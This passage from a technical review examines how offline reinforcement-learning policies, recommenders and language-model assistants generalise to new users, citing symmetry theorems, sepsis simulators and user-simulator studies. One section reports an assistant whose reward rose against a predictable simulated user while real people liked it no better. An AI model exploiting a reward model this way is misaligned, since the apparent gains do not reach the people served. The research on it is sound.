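The bound has a factor of two because the new task can be both worse for the learned policy and better for the ideal policy than the nearest training task. Unlike the theorem of Wang and colleagues, this bound applies to a particular new task, even one that is unusual for the population. However, the number of training tasks needed can grow quickly with the number of ways in which tasks differ. If tasks differ in one respect, measured from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced training tasks put every new task within 0.05 of one of them. If they differ in five independent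 respects, the same closeness in each requires 100,000 training tasks. People differ in more than five ways, so a log of a few dozen users helps with new users only if most of those differences hardly affect the outcome.

Variety can also do harm. *Simple Ingredients* tested a different kind of variety by adding records from a robot pursuing other goals.

*Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that these records significantly lowered the scores of all three offline methods tested, by more than half on a simulated humanoid. The same records improved TD3, an algorithm with no built-in conservatism. A plausible reason is that conservative methods stay close to the recorded behaviour, much of which now served another purpose. The result may therefore not apply to adding data from more users with the same goal.

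### Pessimism that treats similar users alike

Penalties based on coverage can hinder generalisation. Suppose calls work equally well in two towns, but the log contains calls from only one. A pessimistic algorithm will assign calls a high value in that town and a low value in the other, and a network trained on those values may learn that the effect of a call depends on the town.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that this kind of distortion matters more than how pessimistic the values are. They study problems with a symmetry, where certain changes to the state leave the value of every action the same. Their example is a robot arm whose shoulder sits somewhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. Rotating the whole scene does not change the action values. Training uses four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and testing uses positions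 all around the circle.

The main theorem concerns a very wide neural network that learns pessimistic values in the training positions. If those values respect the symmetry and still rank the best action first by a sufficient margin, the network will also choose the best action in new positions, with high probability. The proof has three steps. First, an infinite ensemble of such networks, trained on all four rotations, gives nearly the same values at any rotation, with an error that depends on how far apart the training positions are. Second, a single network's values differ only slightly from the ensemble's. Third, if the margin between the best action and the others is more than twice the sum of these two errors, the best action still ranks first.

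A companion theorem shows that mild pessimism can generalise worse than extreme pessimism. This happens in constructed problems where slightly pessimistic values break the symmetry and rank the actions correctly in training, but incorrectly in some new positions.

One step of the proof does not seem to support Weltevrede and colleagues' claim that the margin required in the main theorem does not depend on the amount of pessimism. The step replaces the size of the pessimistic values with the size of the true ones, on the grounds that pessimistic values are lower. But a lower value can be much larger in size, as −1,000 is compared with 1. Without that step, the required margin grows with the size of the pessimistic values. The conclusion may still hold where pessimism also widens the actual margin, by lowering the values of bad actions more than those of good ones.

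The arm experiment is consistent with that reading. The table gives the average return in new positions, out of a maximum of about 1. The amount of pessimism is the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric values | Asymmetric values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism improved generalisation when the pessimism respected the symmetry and worsened generalisation otherwise. In the bottom row, the network with asymmetric values also failed in training, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalisation does not fully explain that result.

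The researchers supplied the pessimistic values in this experiment, but in offline learning those values depend on the coverage of the data, which is rarely symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL, a standard offline method, on records from a single shoulder position and compared ways of teaching it the 90-degree rotations. These included adding rotated copies of the records and using a consistency loss, which penalises the policy for acting differently in a state and its rotated copy.

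| Data | No rotations | Rotated copies | Consistency loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The consistency loss helped most when the data were imperfect. It requires the policy to treat equivalent states alike whether or not the estimated values are accurate. The evidence comes from one simulated arm and two offline algorithms, and using the method requires knowing the symmetry in advance.

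Geometry guarantees that rotating the arm makes no difference, but there is no similar guarantee that two people will respond alike. Making the app's policy ignore the town means assuming that towns account for none of the variance between users. If that is true, calls in one town are as informative as calls in both. Otherwise, the policy will wrongly apply one town's results to the other, and the log can't show the error because it contains no calls to users in the second town. Checking the assumption requires calling users there.

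## Tests on simulated and real users

Only an experiment can show whether a policy works for people outside its dataset. The cleanest experiment would train several policies on one fixed log, each with a different degree of caution, and test them on people outside that log. None of the studies in this section does all of this. Studies of simulated patients compare cautious and incautious offline methods on new patients, but the patients are neural networks. Research on recommender systems uses real people's responses, but mostly those of people already in the log. The largest test with new people was of language-model assistants, which were trained without a risk measure or a penalty for uncertainty.

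### Simulated patients

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulators of intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Each simulator imitates one patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It combines a simple equation for the patient's physiology with a neural network fitted to that patient's record alone. It predicts six measurements from the doses of three treatments and the time until the next check. That time can vary, whereas older benchmarks such as EpiCare use fixed time steps. The main outcome is a version of the SOFA score, which rates organ failure, with lower scores being better.

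For the offline experiments, the researchers sorted 110 simulated patients into ten clusters, grouping patients whose simulators predicted one another's behaviour well. They kept one patient from each cluster for testing and used the other hundred for training. Each patient's data came from five simulated four-day stays with 20 treatment decisions each, or 100 decisions in all. That is a small dataset for offline learning, although much larger than the coaching app's.

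They compared three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action and has no protection against overestimates. CQL lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. Guarded CQL also penalises state-action pairs far from the centre of the dataset. The table gives the average SOFA score of the ten test patients after four days.

| Training data | DQN | CQL | Guarded CQL |
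| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The test patient's own | 7.81 | 6.55 | 5.82 |
| Ten patients from the same cluster | 7.74 | 7.57 | 7.00 |
| 100 patients from all clusters | 9.34 | 6.98 | 7.06 |

Only the bottom row shows how a policy performs on a new patient. The top row uses data from the test patient, so it is a reference for what a policy could achieve with personal data. The middle row also relies on information about the test patients, because the researchers used their simulators to form the clusters. A patient who has just arrived at a hospital has no such simulator, so doctors would first need another way to choose the cluster.

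In the bottom row, both conservative methods beat DQN by more than two points, while scores within each method typically varied by about one point between patients. This is good evidence, within the simulation, that some protection against overestimated values helps with new patients. The results don't show how much protection is best, because the weight of CQL's penalty was always 5. The extra guard helped when the policy used the patient's own data but made no difference with new patients, possibly because it measures distance from the centre of the data. If the records form separate groups with a gap between them, a point in the gap can be close to the centre and go unpenalized.

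The remaining gap between the rows is harder to close with pessimism. Wang and colleagues generated each patient's data with a treatment policy trained on that patient's simulator. Suppose one patient needs a low dose of a drug and another needs a high dose, even though their measurements look the same. Each receives the right dose, so in the merged dataset both doses seem to work well for patients with those measurements. A policy that cannot tell the two patients apart will give one of them the wrong dose. A penalty for rare actions won't prevent this because neither dose is rare. The coaching app had the same problem when its coaches decided whom to call using knowledge that was not in the log.

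A second experiment suggests that adding more patients would not close the gap either. It used only 15 training patients, each matched with one test patient. With Guarded CQL, the policy trained on all 15 scored 2.0 points worse than treatment policies trained on the test patients themselves, and with 100 training patients the gap was 1.9 points. For ordinary CQL, the gap was 2.2 points with 15 patients and 1.8 with 100. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test patients. If the gap arises because the policy lacks information about what kind of patient it is treating, that information has to be gathered during treatment, as it was for the app's users in the five-day trial of phone calls.

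In the smaller experiment, the similarity of the training patients seems to have mattered more than their number. The Guarded CQL policy trained on one matched patient averaged 8.37, compared with 8.87 for the policy trained on all 15, and did better for ten of the fifteen test patients. Ordinary CQL and DQN showed smaller or comparable differences in the same direction. But in the main experiment, CQL did worse with cluster data than with everyone's data, and Guarded CQL did about equally well with both. Ten or fifteen test patients are too few to tell when training on a cluster is better than training on the larger dataset.

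The ordering was clearer when the policies were trained in simulators instead of on a fixed dataset. Across 70 test patients, one algorithm's final scores averaged 5.63 with the patient's own simulator, 6.61 with the cluster's and 7.34 with the whole population's (lower is better). The cluster policy beat the population policy for 71% of patients. So differences between patients worsen results even when an algorithm can try every action in its simulator.

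Guarded CQL benefited similarly from personal data in a version of the benchmark for patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Ten test patients spent an average of 86% of the time above the minimum safe pressure when the policy had learned from their own data, compared with 62% with cluster data and 65% with data from everyone. This measure ignores pressure that is too high, so a policy can improve its score by overtreating. The underlying records were also synthetic.

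A deeper limitation is that each sepsis simulator is itself a model fitted to a small dataset, the record of one patient under one course of treatment. If doctors never gave that patient a high dose, the simulated response to one comes from the equation and the network's extrapolation. This guess then serves as the truth about the patient in the experiment, so an offline policy that tries the high dose may score well or badly for reasons unrelated to what would have happened in the hospital. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against treating success in the benchmark as evidence of success in deployment, and recommend using the benchmark as a stress test.

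### Recommendations from logged data

A recommender system chooses videos, products or songs to show a user. The log used for offline learning is a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most cells are blank. A typical method first trains a model to predict the missing responses, then trains a policy to choose a sequence of items, using the predictions as rewards. To limit model exploitation, several methods subtract an uncertainty penalty from the predicted reward.

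*ROLeR* (Zhang and Liu, 2024) uses similar users instead of an ensemble to predict rewards and measure uncertainty. For each user, the method finds the k nearest neighbours in the training data and averages their responses to an item. It then multiplies this average by 1 − d, where d is the average distance to those neighbours. If the neighbours rate a film at 4 on average and their average distance is 0.1, the predicted reward is 3.6. For an unusual user whose neighbours are at an average distance of 0.4, it is 2.4.

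This penalty addresses the question of new users more directly than the ones in earlier sections, because it grows as a user becomes less like anyone in the data. But in the formula as given, d depends only on the user and is the same for every item. For the unusual user, a film with an average rating of 3 falls to 1.8, and the film rated 4 still ranks first. The discount therefore cannot steer that user away from a particular poorly documented film. It changes the balance between the predicted rewards and a separate bonus for variety, and it gives unusual users less influence on a policy that serves everyone. (Zhang and Liu also describe the method as a weighted average of neighbours, with closer ones counting for more. That version could change the order of the films.)

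*DARLR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps revising the reward estimates during training. A second learning program selects reference users for each recommendation, and receives a reward for choosing people who are similar to the current user but not too similar to one another. The penalty is the size of the latest change in the estimated reward, divided by the sum of the similarity and diversity scores. For a change of 0.3, the penalty is 0.25 if the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and 0.6 if they are 0.3 and 0.2.

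There is reason for caution while the estimate is still changing, but it may also be wrong after it settles. If all the reference users share the same unusual taste, the estimate can settle quickly on a value that doesn't suit the current user, and the penalty then vanishes.

Both papers report tests on two logs of video viewing, one of shopping ratings and one of music ratings. The table shows the total reward in simulated sessions of up to 30 recommendations. MBPO has no uncertainty penalty, MOPO has one, and DORL, a method from 2023, has both a penalty and a bonus for variety. The last row comes from training directly on the test rewards, which gives an approximate upper limit.

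| Method | KuaiRec (video) | KuaiRand (video) | Coat (shopping) | Yahoo (music) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPO | 12.0 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| MOPO | 11.4 | 10.9 | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| DORL | 20.5 | 11.9 | 71.4 | 66.4 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 13.5 | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| DARLR | 35.2 | 13.8 | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| Training on the test rewards | 36.7 | 14.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 |

The most useful comparison for judging pessimism is between MBPO and MOPO. On these logs, adding a standard uncertainty penalty made almost no difference, slightly lowering scores on KuaiRec and slightly raising them on Yahoo. The big improvements came with ROLeR, and in Zhang and Liu's own ablation, the better reward estimates contributed more than the new penalty. DARLR's further gains are small. On KuaiRec, the increase from 33.2 to 35.2 is less than one standard deviation of either method's scores.

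The form of the penalty did matter once the reward estimates were good. Zhang and Liu tried several forms and tuned the strength of each separately. On KuaiRand, subtracting a multiple of the average distance gave a total reward of 10.7, compared with 13.5 for the version they adopted. The lower figure is worse than DORL's, so a poorly chosen penalty cancelled the whole benefit of the better reward estimates. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on the same dataset, where giving DARLR the fixed penalty from ROLeR reduced its score from 13.8 to 11.5. These experiments compared different forms of penalty, so they don't show how performance changes as one penalty becomes gradually stronger.

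As a side effect, pessimism makes a recommendation policy favor popular items, whose estimates are the most certain because they have the most records. Suppose a popular video has 10,000 recorded views and a new one has 25, and viewers finish about half of the videos they start. The standard error of the completion rate is about 0.005 for the popular video and 0.10 for the new one. With a penalty of one standard error, the new video would need an estimated completion rate of almost 0.60 to rank above a popular video estimated at 0.50. The policy would mostly recommend popular videos, and the next log would contain even more views of them. Researchers call this the Matthew effect.

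The published results show some signs that pessimism can narrow what a system recommends. Both papers report how strongly recommendations concentrate on dominant categories. On KuaiRec, this measure rises from 0.36 with MBPO to 0.48 with MOPO, and on KuaiRand it rises from 0.31 to 0.34. CQL, which keeps the policy close to the recorded choices, reaches 0.78 on KuaiRand. But UCB, which favours uncertain items, also reaches about 0.8 on both datasets, so pessimism is evidently not the only cause of narrow recommendations.

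DORL's variety bonus is meant to counteract the narrowing. The bonus grows with the variety of items that past users went on to after a similar sequence. On KuaiRec, DORL has a concentration of 0.38, and its sessions average 27 recommendations, compared with 13 for MOPO. DORL's average reward per recommendation is lower than MOPO's (0.77 against 0.89), so its entire gain in total reward comes from longer sessions.

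The rules of the test explain much of this. A simulated user leaves as soon as a category reappears within a few recommendations, so narrow recommendations end the session almost by definition. Real people get bored too, but they may also watch four cookery videos in a row. A different rule for leaving could change the results for the variety bonus, as well as the length of CQL's sessions, which lasted only three recommendations on KuaiRec.

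These tests also give little evidence of how well a policy would work for new users, because the training and test data contain different recommendations for the same users. In Coat, for example, 290 shoppers rated products they picked themselves for the training data and randomly chosen products for the test data. This is a fair test of whether a method can correct for the choices that produced the log. The rewards in KuaiRec are real responses, because its table of responses from 1,411 test users is nearly complete. In the other three datasets, the researchers filled the gaps in the test data with a fitted model, so the policy's score partly depends on that model's errors.

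### Assistants that practise on simulated people

Developers of language-model assistants face a similar problem. They want an assistant to handle whole conversations well, but letting a half-trained one practise on thousands of people is slow and sometimes unsafe. So they build a simulated user and train the assistant with that instead. The simulated user acts as the transition model, because its replies determine what the assistant must respond to next. The assistant learns by trial and error in this simulation, much as a policy does in model-based offline learning.

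*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tests how the choice of simulated user affects real people. The researchers trained copies of one small language model with the same algorithm and scoring rules, and changed only the simulated user. The simplest was another language model told to act like a person asking for help. The second started with a real user's opening message, and the third also had a personality trait, such as impatience. The last was a model fine-tuned to predict what real users wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

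They scored the assistants on 1,024 conversations kept out of training, using a checklist of about eleven requirements for each conversation. They also compared three of the assistants in a study with 283 people. A win rate of 50% means an assistant did no better than the untrained model.

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate on the test conversations | Win rate with people |
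| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 51.1% | – | – |
| Language model playing a user | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| The same, with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | – |
| The same, with personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | – |
| Model fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with an ordinary role-playing model earned more reward as training went on, but people liked it no better than the untrained one. The test with real users thus exposed model exploitation, which Suh and colleagues attribute to the role-playing model's predictability. Its messages were cooperative and better organised than those of real users, so the assistant practised on a narrow range of conversations.

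Real opening messages and personalities together raised the checklist score by 4.1 percentage points over the simplest role-playing version, about half of the 7.9-point gain from fine-tuning. The rest seems to have required training the simulated user on real data. Increasing the fine-tuned user from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate on the test conversations from 68% to 75%, while larger role-playing models brought no clear improvement. This resembles the problem of uncertainty sets that omit the true environment. More variety helps up to a point, but a varied collection of unrealistic users may still not include anyone who behaves like a real one.

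The benefit also depended on the task. The assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulated users differed most from those trained with the simplest ones in creative writing, role play and editing, by 10 to 13 percentage points on the checklist. They did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming, where success depends more on finding a correct answer than on how the conversation goes.

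The study with people is the most direct evidence in this section that a policy trained on a model of users can work for new users. The policy's win rate over the old version was 58% with people, compared with 68% in the automated test. Training maximised the average score and did not penalise uncertainty about the simulated user, so the study does not show whether a more cautious assistant would have done better. The overall win rate could also hide groups of people who preferred the old version.

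*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* uses the same checklist for another kind of learned user.

That 2026 paper reports that assistants scored highest on the benchmark when they trained with its own simulated users, especially when those users also supplied the reward. It did not test this with people.

### Does practice with one simulated user transfer to others?

Developers can cheaply test an assistant on simulated users absent from its training. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale. They first trained a simulated user on human conversations, including some in which people explained why they wrote each message and how they felt about the reply. They then taught it 13 awkward habits they had found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or ignoring a request for clarification.

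One of their comparisons shows that the choice of simulated user matters even before any training. A language-model agent that carries out customer-service tasks with software tools completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users. The same agent completed between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users, but only about 48% with two smaller models that had no special training as users. With simulated users built for the purpose, its success rate was closer to the rate with real users but still differed by up to 10 percentage points.

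The researchers then trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, and tested both with nine other simulated users across eight kinds of task. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, even though one of them was GPT-5.6, which is presumably more like GPT-5.5 than like MIMESIS.

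An extra form of feedback raised the average to 31.1. After each conversation, another model read the simulated user's private thoughts and wrote a short note on how the agent could have responded better. Training then favoured the words in the agent's reply that became more likely when the agent could see the note. The agent does not receive these notes in deployment.

These results show that what an agent learns from one simulated user can carry over to others. However, the nine test users are all language models and may behave alike in ways that people don't, just as the members of an ensemble can make the same error. Phan and colleagues report comparing the trained agents only on simulated users. The 3.4-point gain is also small compared with the gap between simulated and real users in the customer-service comparison, so it would be risky to assume that the agents would rank the same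 with real users.

Another way to prepare an agent for difficult users is to make the practice harder. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence of a simulated user's reply a fixed probability of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible. The simulated user still had all the information and acted as if the agent had heard the full reply, so the only change was in what reached the agent. The table gives the success rates of a four-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, one for shop customer service and one for bookings.

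| Sentences hidden in training | Shop, none hidden | Shop, 40% hidden | Bookings, none hidden | Bookings, 40% hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| None | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Training on harder users did not reliably improve results with harder users. In the shop tasks, it did no better than normal training when 40% of sentences were missing, and it lowered scores by about seven to nine points when nothing was missing. The best result for bookings, 77.1%, is only 2.5 points above the score after normal training, while three runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing easy and hard users, or making users gradually harder, also produced no gain larger than this noise.

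Training in a harsh environment is a risky way to seek robustness. Unlike solving a robust MDP, it gives the learning algorithm less information, and the algorithm may fail to find the policy that would handle that environment well. The agents here could not tell which details they were missing, and labelled about half of the details they had already received as missing. When told that replies might be incomplete, they asked for repetition five times as often, but their success rates barely changed.

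Bao and colleagues got better results by changing how the agent learned. Before each action, the agent writes down what the task requires, what is still missing and how it is trying to get it. The training algorithm, STAGPO, then compares actions from different conversations that reached the same situation. If two agents lack a travel date and one asks for it while the other repeats a failed search, the algorithm can credit the question rather than every action in the successful conversation.

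With 40% of sentences hidden in the booking tasks, STAGPO scored 81.5% with the larger model and the standard algorithm scored 74.8%. With a smaller model, the scores were 76.8% and 72.0%. However, STAGPO also began with a short phase of imitating successful example dialogues, which the standard algorithm lacked, and the smaller model's gain of 4.8 points is within the variation between runs that Bao and colleagues cite elsewhere. Stronger evidence for STAGPO's advantage is that it had the highest score for both models at every level of missing information in the booking tasks.

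The written record works much like the belief in an epistemic POMDP, although it is a list of facts instead of a probability distribution. Both let the policy respond to what it does not know about a particular user. Exposing the agent to more difficult users did not by itself give it that ability.

Doroudi and colleagues proposed testing tutoring policies on several simulated students, because a policy that works well under one model of how students learn may do badly under another. A policy that does well under all the models is a safer choice than one that depends on a single model. As with an uncertainty set, though, good results are reassuring only to the extent that at least one of the models resembles the real students.

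### Trials that learn from their participants

Two mobile health projects, IntelligentPooling and Oralytics, come closest to the coaching app. Both use algorithms that decide when to send people prompts and keep learning from their responses. A central question for such algorithms is how much one participant's responses should influence the prompts sent to another.

The variances from the previous section help answer this question. Suppose the app wants to predict how often an existing user will respond to calls. It could use the average of that user's m recorded calls, whose error has variance σ²/m, or the average over a large population, whose error has variance τ². The population average is better when m is less than σ²/τ². If the mean response rate is 0.7 and the standard deviation between users is 0.1, then σ² is 0.20 and τ² is 0.01, so a user's own average becomes the better predictor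 only after 20 calls.

A weighted combination does better than either. The best weight on the user's own average is

τ²/(τ² + σ²/m),

which is 0.2 after five calls and 0.5 after twenty. In the earlier half-and-half population, the weight is already about 0.5 after a single call. IntelligentPooling follows this principle of partial pooling, and lets the data determine how strongly participants' records should inform one another.

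Oralytics, which sends prompts to encourage tooth brushing, fully pools its participants' data. This does little harm if people respond alike, but if they differ a lot, it ignores what each person's own responses show.

Neither project offers much guidance on how cautious an offline policy should be with people who aren't in its training data. Both algorithms learn online, so they can correct a bad first guess as responses arrive, and they train on data from the same people who receive the prompts. A fixed policy trained on an old log would have neither advantage.
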